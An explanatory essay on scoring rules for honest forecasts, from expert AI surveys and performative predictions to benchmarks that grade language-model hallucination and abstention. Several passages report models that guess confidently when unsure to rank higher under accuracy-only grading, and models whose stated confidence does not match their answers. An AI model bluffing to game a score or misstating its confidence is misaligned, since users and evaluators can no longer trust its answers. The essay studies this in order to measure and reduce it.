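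Flat pay gives respondents no reason to lie, but no reason to report honestly either. LEAP therefore adds prizes for accuracy, based on scoring rules, and prizes for the best written explanations. The organisers keep the criteria for judging explanations secret so that respondents cannot tailor their answers to them. If the accuracy prizes go only to the top scorers, they tempt respondents to misreport their probabilities to improve their chance of a high rank, as rank-based prizes usually do.

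LEAP settles some questions with outside data and others with the panel's own later answers. One question of the second kind concerned which of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid, would best match AI progress by 2030. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance of being the best match. After criticism, they corrected this to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose that scenario. The two can differ a great deal, because an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 25% for the rapid scenario if she expected a quarter of the panel to choose it.

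The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran in 2022, asked participants to predict long-range events and each other's forecasts of those events. The organisers could score the predictions about forecasts long before the outcomes were known. The AI Impacts surveys, which go to researchers who have published machine-learning papers, don't ask respondents to predict each other's answers. The 2023 round offered a flat reward for taking part.

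### How the near-term forecasts have turned out

Experts have tended to expect too little progress on AI benchmarks. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave AI systems a low chance of winning the mathematics gold medal they later won. A later LEAP survey covered LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% for 2026, although GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

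In the survey of April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it would take a human expert, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. When the survey opened, the best system could handle tasks of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed and with more than seven months of the year left, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

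These misses all concern the pace of AI progress, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated errors would be. They also concern benchmarks, and an expert who underestimates test scores may not underestimate AI's effects on jobs or on the risk of catastrophe. The AI Impacts surveys offer a weaker sign of the same tendency. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and the 2023 respondents put that date at 2047. A thirteen-year shift in one year suggests that the earlier estimate had little basis, though nobody yet knows whether the later one is more accurate.

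The schemes that economists have proposed for questions without a timely answer all compare forecasters with each other, so they can reward inaccurate forecasts when most forecasters err in the same direction. If LEAP had paid respondents for being close to the median on LiveCodeBench Pro, someone who correctly said 33% would have earned less than someone who said 14%.

### Scoring against an aggregate

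In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) replace the outcome with a proxy that is available immediately, such as a combined forecast. In the version based on the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the report and the proxy. A forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the value she expects the proxy to take, which is her honest belief only if she expects the proxy to be right on average.

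Scoring forecasts against a good proxy instead of the outcome removes much of the luck. With outcome scoring, a forecaster who knows that each event has a 60% chance needs about 370 questions to stand out from one who always says 50%. With a proxy of 60%, the first forecaster's penalty is zero on every question and the second's is 0.01. Using data from a large geopolitical tournament, Witkowski and colleagues found that proxy scoring was competitive with ordinary proper scoring when there were few questions.

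But if the proxy is 50%, the forecaster who knows the truth gets the penalty and the other gets none. When a group shares an error, its proxy contains that error too, and the scoring rewards members for repeating it. The tournament test is reassuring about the kind of geopolitical events forecasters have practised on, but it can't show how accurate the aggregate forecast is for AGI.

### Predicting the other team

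Reciprocal scoring explicitly asks forecasters to predict other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good records into separate teams and ask each one to predict the other team's median, with larger prizes for closer predictions. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and reach a sensible answer, forecasters can best match that answer by working hard and reporting the answer they reach themselves.

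The same payments can also reward careless forecasts. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change, and the careless answer pays as much as the careful one. If Bob and Charlie know that at least one participant always does the serious modelling, only the careful answer remains an equilibrium. This argument assumes that careful forecasters will all reach the same number, though that number could be wrong.

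Private knowledge creates a subtler problem. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, and each forecaster then finds separate evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. A forecaster whose evidence points to "yes" believes 70%. If the answer is "yes", most of the other team will have found similar evidence, and its honest median will be 70%. If the answer is "no", its honest median will be 30%. She therefore expects a median of 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%, and that is her best report if she is penalized for the squared distance from the median. If the other team reasons the same way, its median will be 58% or 42%, and her best report falls to 53.2%. If everyone keeps reasoning this way, all the reports end at 50% and contain only what everyone knew at the start.

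Karger and colleagues answer that large teams should share their evidence freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding some document, the team will miss it only 0.5% of the time, so a forecaster who has read it can safely use it. They also propose anonymous teams to prevent collusion, and outside judges to reward good reasoning. They add that superforecasters' good records give participants less reason to expect a biased answer from the other team. But those records come mostly from shorter-range questions, and on AI benchmarks the superforecasters have made the same kind of error as the experts.

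An experiment tested reciprocal scoring with 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about three and a half weeks ahead. One group competed for $100 prizes based on squared error against the outcome. The reciprocal scoring group competed for the same prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group received prizes at random. Median standardised errors (lower is better) were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Reciprocal scoring produced almost the same accuracy as scoring against the outcome, and clearly more than random prizes. On a measure that also used the forecasters' stated ranges, it did slightly but significantly worse than scoring against the outcome.

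The superforecasters in that experiment were the most accurate group, so predicting their forecasts was a good way to predict the outcomes. The experiment could not test what happens when the reference panel is wrong.

### Markets that settle themselves

A self-resolving market scores participants against a reference forecaster who is meant to have more information than they do. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a design in which participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few participants receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid the improvement in log score over the previous forecast, calculated with the final forecast in place of the outcome.

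Suppose the market stands at 50% and a participant moves it to 70%. If the final forecast is 80%, she earns 0.8 × log₂(70/50) + 0.2 × log₂(30/50), or about 0.24 bits. If the final forecast is 50%, she loses about 0.13 bits.

She has a reason to try to influence the final forecast, because confident agreement pays more than hesitant agreement. Starting from 50%, she earns 0.03 bits if she and the final forecaster both say 60%. If she says 90% and that pulls the final forecast up to 85%, she earns 0.37 bits. The design therefore requires a minimum number of forecasters between each paid forecaster and the last one. The people in between bring independent evidence, which outweighs the effect of her exaggeration. With enough of them, honesty is her best strategy as long as the others are honest too.

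A participant who repeats the current forecast doesn't improve it, so she earns nothing unless she is among the last few. But a participant can still be rewarded for an error that others share. Suppose she misreads an article and moves the market from 50% to 80%, and everyone after her makes the same mistake and leaves the forecast there. She earns 0.28 bits, as much as if the article had really supported 80%. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that participants start with the same correct understanding of how evidence relates to the outcome, and that their evidence is independent given the outcome.

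*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review, compares a self-resolving market to a bubble with no underlying value. It discusses a prediction market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The prices correctly predicted 75% of the replication outcomes. But the participants believed they were trading in an ordinary market, so their success doesn't show that people forecast well when they know that only other forecasts count. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves describe the experimental record of related methods as limited and mixed.

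### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Each respondent gives an answer and estimates what share of the others will give each answer. If 40% answer "yes" and the typical estimate was 25%, everyone who answered "yes" earns log₂(40/25), or 0.68 bits. Those who answered "no" lose 0.32 bits, since 60% gave that answer against a typical estimate of 75%. Respondents also score higher for estimating these shares accurately.

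Honesty can be an equilibrium because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. In the earlier example, where evidence points the right way 70% of the time, someone who leans towards "yes" expects 58% of the others to lean the same way, while someone who leans towards "no" expects only 42% to lean towards "yes". Each therefore expects the group to underestimate how common their own view is, and expects to gain by stating it. As with the self-resolving market, the proof holds only if respondents start from the same assumptions and reason correctly from them. Karger and colleagues report that a 2017 study by Frank and co-authors found that the method improved honesty in online surveys.

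The score depends only on how common an answer is and how common people thought it would be. If 40% of AI experts hold the same false theory and their colleagues expected 25% to hold it, each believer earns 0.68 bits for that answer. The score doesn't penalize coordinated copying either. When its two parts have equal weight, the total over all respondents is always zero, so a group that agrees beforehand to answer "no" and to predict that everyone will answer "no" has the same average score as an honest group.

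None of the four schemes can replace a forecasting record on questions that resolve. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend such measures as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, and argue that the effort would be worthwhile even if it only improved forecasts one to five years ahead. LEAP's panel-settled questions have one advantage over reciprocal scoring. A panel that votes in 2030 will know much more about AI in 2030 than today's panel does, so a respondent who disagrees with her colleagues now can hope that events will persuade them.

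### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scoring rules also assume that a forecast does not affect the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. A prominent forecast about AI could easily violate it. If a respected panel announces a high risk of a serious AI accident, legislators may tighten regulation, which would lower the risk.

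Suppose the chance of an accident is 50% if the forecaster reports 0%, and falls steadily to zero if she reports 100%. For a report p, the chance is then 0.5 × (1 − p). Only one report matches the chance that results from it: one third. Under the Brier score, the forecaster does best with a different report:

| Report | Resulting chance of an accident | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 0.230 |
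| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.222 |
| 37.5% | 31.25% | 0.219 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.250 |

As in the original derivation, the expected score is the event's uncertainty, f(1 − f), plus the squared gap between the report and f, where f is the event's chance after the report has had its effect. But the forecaster can now reduce the uncertainty by frightening the legislators a little more than the facts justify, which moves f further from 50%. A small exaggeration reduces the uncertainty by more than it increases the squared gap.

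Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper rule. Under mild conditions, the best report almost never matches the resulting probability. They mainly study self-fulfilling forecasts, with f(p) = p* + α(p − p*), where p* is the one honest report and α, between 0 and 1, measures the forecaster's influence. (The accident example has the same form with p* = 1/3 and α = −1/2.) Under the Brier score, the report can differ from the resulting probability by up to α/2. If raising her report by ten points raises the true probability by only two, a forecaster may therefore still misstate that probability by up to ten points.

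There can also be several honest reports. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each produce the probability they state. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better. The two extreme forecasts therefore score equally well, and better than the middle one, even though the 10% forecast probably saves the bank and the 90% forecast probably ruins it.

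For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that make the misreport as small as one likes. These rules need very uneven stakes, perhaps paying millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can do this. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

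Another approach is to set each forecast to the frequency that followed the previous one, without looking for the report that earns the highest reward. In the accident example, a first report of 50% leads to accidents 25% of the time. Reporting 25% then leads to 37.5%, reporting 37.5% leads to 31.25%, and the sequence settles at one third. This requires many similar events, so it suits training an AI system better than making a single forecast about 2050. It also leaves the choice between honest reports to chance. In the bank example, a first forecast below 60% would end at 10%, and one above 60% would end at 90%.

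### Paying for advice

The incentive to influence events is strongest when the forecaster also recommends what to do. Suppose a ministry asks an expert which of two AI programmes to fund and how likely the recommended programme is to succeed, and pays $10 × (1 − Brier score) for the forecast. One programme has a 50% chance of success, and the other is certain to fail. The expert earns $7.50 by recommending the first and forecasting honestly, but $10 by recommending the second and correctly predicting its failure.

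Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that if the payment must never tempt the expert away from the best recommendation, the only thing about the programme's results that it can strictly reward him for reporting honestly is their expected value to the ministry. The ministry can't also pay him for saying how uncertain the result is, or which of two equally bad failures is more likely, because any such reward would again favour programmes whose results are easy to predict.

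Giving or selling the expert a stake in the project does work. Suppose the ministry offers 100 shares that each pay $1 if the recommended programme succeeds, at a price that rises steadily from zero for the first to $1 for the last. An expert who thinks the programme has a 50% chance of success buys 50 shares at an average of 25 cents and expects to gain $12.50. He would buy none in the hopeless programme, so he recommends the better one. The number he buys reveals his estimate. With several experts, the client must not let anyone bet against the project, since that person could profit from giving bad advice.

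The ministry might prefer to ask for a forecast under each policy and decide for itself. But governments may be more likely to regulate AI after serious accidents, so a forecaster who thinks regulation prevents accidents could still honestly predict more of them in a world with regulation. Karger and colleagues discuss the same problem for mask mandates and COVID-19 deaths. To avoid it, they asked two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters to imagine that the government adopted each policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Nobody can observe most of these scenarios, so the teams worked under reciprocal scoring. Their forecasts converged, and the researchers judged in hindsight that the resulting policy advice was sound. The convergence is weak evidence of accuracy because the prize rewarded agreement.

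## Tests of finished models: accuracy grading and stated penalties

Factual questions with known answers avoid the long delays and disputed definitions of expert surveys, because a grader can check a model's answers against an answer key immediately. Whether a model gains by admitting ignorance depends on how many points the grader gives for "I don't know".

Finished models no longer learn from their scores, but developers use results on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to choose which models to release. Users can also state the grading rule in a prompt.

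### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Accuracy-only grading gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. If it guesses on 365 such questions, it will gain about one point on average and give about 364 wrong answers without losing any points.

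In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models that guess when unsure to students who bluff in exams. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood like this a hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues also imagine an honest model and an otherwise identical one that always guesses when unsure. Suppose both know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The honest model declines to answer those 40 and scores 60. The guesser averages 64, so it would rank first on a leaderboard despite giving an average of 36 wrong answers.

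*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the argument, includes a short proof. If one of a finite list of possible answers must be right, at least one has a chance above zero of being right, so abstaining is never the best response under accuracy grading.

Hallucinations begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and grading explains why they persist. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the share of facts a model hallucinates after pretraining will be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training can reduce these errors. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language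 models hallucinate*, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

To see how common accuracy-only grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used in four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it could still score an unhelpful "I don't know" lower (3 or 4 points out of 10) than a fair answer containing hallucinations (5 or 6). Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some less prominent tests treat "I don't know" as the right answer, but the ten included several whose results AI companies regularly publish.

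Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Result on SimpleQA, no grading rule in the prompt | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong answers | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 43% | 21% |
| Score per 100 questions if each error costs one point | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess whenever they were unsure, GPT-5-mini scored higher, with 21.8% right to o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per 100 than before and got about six more right, a success rate of roughly 9%, compared with 43% on the questions it had chosen to answer. The two figures come from separate runs, but the difference is large enough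 to suggest that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained where it would have been wrong.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmark questions and adding the grading rule to each one. Their rule gives 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p points on average and abstaining scores t, so a model should answer only if p is above the confidence threshold t. With t = 0.75, a model that is 80% sure should answer and one that is 70% sure should abstain.

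A penalty for errors creates the same incentive. Subtracting t from the scores for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer gives 1 − t, 0 and −t. Dividing by 1 − t then gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t). Neither step changes whether answering or abstaining is better. The penalty for an error is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

A single threshold reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below t, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Testing at many thresholds reveals more. Suppose a model has confidence q in an answer and is tested at every threshold from 0 to 1, answering at those below q and abstaining at the rest. Its average score is 1 − (1 − q)²/2 if the answer is right and 1/2 − q²/2 if it is wrong. These scores equal 1 and 1/2, respectively, minus half the Brier score of the model's confidence. A test across all thresholds is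 therefore equivalent to scoring the model's confidence with the Brier score and adding a bonus for being right.

Stating the rule also resolves an ambiguity in ordinary use. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. No single threshold suits every question, because an invented weight limit for a lift does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold.

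### Four frontier models under a stated rule

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested whether stated rules would make a simple safeguard against hallucination look worthwhile. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows each model's average score without and with this check:

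| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score if an error costs 1 point, no rule stated | Score if an error costs 1 point, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's overall accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it, but it raises every model's score when a point is deducted for each error. It raises Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the questions it answers from about 72% to 87%, so agreement between the two answers is informative. Stating the penalty also helped without the check, most of all for Grok 4, whose score rose by 0.20.

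When the stated rule had no penalty, the check also raised accuracy by one or two points. But for that condition Kalai and colleagues changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so the small gain doesn't show that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

The models abstained more as the threshold t rose, with one exception. But without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by always abstaining, which scores zero.

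If a model answers a share c of the questions and gets a share a of those right, its average reward is ca + (1 − c)t, which equals t + c(a − t). A model that always abstains earns t, so a model does better than that only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is above t. At t = 0.75, all four models were right on less than 75% of the questions they answered.

Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, whose models they tested alongside those of competitors. They published their code and describe the experiment as a demonstration rather than a controlled comparison between companies.

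### Raising the penalty, or the reward for abstaining

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models responded much less to the stakes. Its framework, RiskEval, states a penalty for wrong answers and gives zero points for abstaining. The paper tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties of up to 100 points. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

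The models kept answering almost every question, both on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, and on easier tests of science and arithmetic. Their accuracy and stated confidence changed little with the penalty. Also telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then counted every answer as an abstention if the model's stated confidence was below the threshold implied by the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.537 to −0.087. The scores are scaled to the size of the penalty, so −1 means roughly that every answer is wrong, and 0 is the score for always abstaining.

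The threshold helped all ten models, but none reached zero. With a penalty of at least 10 points, the threshold is at least 91%, so the remaining losses came from answers that the models had called at least 91% likely to be right. GPT-5-mini would have done better by always abstaining than by using its stated confidence.

The models failed to follow their stated confidence, but that confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that the models know they may be wrong but fail to act on it. On this benchmark the models' expected calibration errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% and had a calibration error of 0.50. If it was overconfident in every confidence group, it was right only about 39% of the time.

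Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, varied the reward for abstaining as well. They gave GPT-5 mini questions from PopQA, a benchmark that includes many obscure facts. After each abstention, they asked the model for its best guess anyway, to count how many right and wrong answers it had withheld. If the reward is R for a right answer, −β for a wrong one and γ for abstaining, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above (β + γ)/(R + β).

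| Stated points: right / wrong / abstain | Best policy | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | Answer if more than 70% sure | 48% | 90% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | Answer if more than 99.4% sure | 47% | 91% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | Answer if more than 1.4% sure | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 changed almost nothing. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect, but not large enough. Abstaining then earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, so abstaining was better even when the model was certain of its answer, but GPT-5 mini still gave about two thirds of its right answers.

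Other parts of the prompt mattered as much as the stated payoffs. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions when Zong and colleagues asked for its confidence, and 25% when they didn't. When they told models simply to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and the small model Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%.

### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

RiskEval suggests that models' decisions have little to do with their confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. First they had each model choose an answer and measured its confidence from the probability it gave to that answer. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

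GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, mostly those on which its earlier confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or topic did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, although the prompt named no threshold.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed the internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt) of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between its activations on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. The experiment is slightly less conclusive because the researchers had chosen the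 50 questions by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to abstaining, so the difference in activations may partly represent a tendency to abstain.

Kumaran and colleagues also told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, but GPT-4o was far too cautious. According to the fitted model, when GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%, though it should have answered at any threshold below 80%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, even though a blind guess among the four options has a 25% chance of being right.

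A model may abstain based on its confidence even when that confidence is a poor guide to whether it knows the answer. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all, and 69.1% of those it chose to answer when it could abstain. It declined 57% of the questions, and would have got about 60% of those right if its answers had stayed the same.

### One line of formatting

Moon separates the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording around it. His main tests use twelve versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including OLMo 3 7B and Tulu 3 8B. The prompts state the threshold and reward in the wording Kalai and colleagues proposed. Half of them add one line, which tells the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the share of 500 questions on which the models abstained:

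| Model | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Added line, no rule | Added line, t = 0.5 | Added line, t = 0.75 | Added line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the twelve | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

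At t = 0.75, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although the rule requires abstention to rise with t.

Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but it also hardly changed in Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, where it had plenty of room. The models' decisions were also inconsistent. With the original wording, a version declined an average of 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. No fixed level of confidence in an answer can justify both decisions, though the stated threshold might itself have changed the model's confidence.

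Moon also tested whether the models could apply a threshold to a probability he gave them. He showed a model its own answer, told it the answer had, for example, an 80% chance of being right, and stated the rule. An answer with that probability should pass at t = 0.5 and fail at t = 0.9. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it perfectly, the twelve versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, but raising the threshold barely changed their decisions about their own answers.

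Applying the threshold outside the model worked better in one setting. Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to convert its response into a realistic probability. A program then gave the answer only if that probability was above t. At t = 0.5, this procedure answered 46% of the questions, with 71% accuracy. It clearly outperformed the added line, with which the models answered only 7%.

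The advantage depended on fitting the conversion on suitable questions, because a threshold works well only when the probabilities it is applied to are accurate. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA, a general trivia set, and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the procedure did worse than always abstaining.

### Teaching a model to follow the threshold

Moon then tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow the stated threshold, using examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Afterwards the model answered 31% of the questions at 0.5, but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that was not in the training examples. At 0.75 it answered 1%, and adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question raised that to more than 90%, so abstention depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

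Training on four thresholds worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it almost never contradicted itself. It still failed a test that Moon had set in advance, which compared its decisions with the rule used to produce its training examples. The short-reply sentence again made it answer nearly every question.

In a separate test, Moon trained OLMo 3 to state realistic confidence. In two of three runs, the model learned to report 29% confidence in almost every answer, which was close to its actual accuracy of about a third. Its Brier score improved by about 0.30 over the original model's near-certain reports but, like the base-rate forecaster's probabilities, its reported confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

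A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better in both kinds of training, though Moon ran each only once. The failures on OLMo 3 therefore don't show that training can't work.

### Why the experiments disagree

Model size may partly explain the different results. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally abstained more at stricter thresholds, but Moon's small models did not. Moon also found that in three model families, the larger version responded more strongly to a supplied probability. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did better than always abstaining at t = 0.75, which none of the twelve small versions did with the original wording. But size can't be the whole explanation, because RiskEval found almost no response in several large commercial models.

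The task wording also differed. Kumaran and colleagues gave the threshold as a percentage and told the model exactly what to do above and below it. They also described abstaining as asking a better-informed model for advice. In RiskEval the model had to derive the threshold from a penalty, and it received no points for abstaining.

Kumaran and colleagues also selected prompts and models that produced abstentions. With their standard wording, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%, so they wrote 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it had abstained on only 4% of questions when free to choose. Their results show that models can use confidence to decide whether to abstain, but not how often they do so under an ordinary prompt.

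The findings on rewards for abstaining are harder to reconcile. Zong and colleagues found a large effect on GPT-5 mini, while Moon found almost none when he raised the reward in his prompts, t, from 0.5 to 0.9. Moon suggests that models may respond more to whether abstaining earns a reward than to the size of the reward. The changes he tested were also much smaller than a hundredfold increase.

Grading also affects the count of abstentions. A model answering multiple-choice questions abstains clearly, by printing the number 5, but in free text it may ramble without committing to an answer. In Moon's tests with the original wording, 12.7% of replies explicitly abstained near the start, and the language model that graded them counted another 7.7% as abstentions. For one experimental model, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a simple search for abstaining phrases counted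 1%.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating two abilities as one. The first is declining the questions on which a model is least confident, and the second is adjusting how confident it must be to answer as the penalty for errors changes. GPT-4o tended to do the first, so its confidence shaped its decisions. But a model can do this and still keep nearly the same cutoff when the penalty rises from 1 to 100. Kumaran and colleagues provide good evidence of the first ability and evidence of a distorted form of the second. RiskEval and Moon's experiments mainly test the second.

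Moon's paper is the most direct test of the proposed wording, but it has limits. He is an independent researcher working alone, and the evidence that he fixed his hypotheses in advance is mostly his own record. He tested only short factual questions, on models far smaller than those most people use. His results give reason to distrust high abstention rates, but they don't measure how the best current systems behave.

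### How recent models score

Some published tests now penalise errors or score confidence. Kalai and colleagues report that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and performance report that accompanies the model, uses a "net score" of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. This rewards answering whenever a model is more than 50% sure.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, achieved 57% accuracy on it, the highest any model had reached, but was confidently wrong nearly nine times out of ten when it lacked the answer. If that rate applies to the 43% of questions it did not get right, it answered about 38 questions in 100 wrongly and declined only about five. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score about +19. With a three-point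 penalty, which corresponds to t = 0.75, it would score about −57, far below the 0 that a model would get by declining every question.

Humanity's Last Exam collects models' stated confidence and reports their calibration error. In mid-2025 most models had errors above 70% and accuracy below 30%. In RiskEval, newer models had errors of 0.47 to 0.85 on the same questions. Those figures come from different prompts and may use a different formula, but they also show severe overconfidence.

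Kalai and colleagues object to using this measure as a test for hallucination. A model that reports 0% confidence in every answer has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong and the largest possible error if they are all right.

### What a threshold separates, and how to check

A stated threshold separates answers in which a model has high confidence from those in which it has low confidence. It does not separate knowledge from overconfidence. Suppose three models obey the rule perfectly on 100 questions:

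| Model | Share of its answers that are right | Stated confidence | Score at t = 0.75, error costs 3 | Score at t = 0.9, error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 60% | 95% on every answer | −60 | −300 |
| Knows only its average | 80% | 80% on every answer | +20 | 0 |
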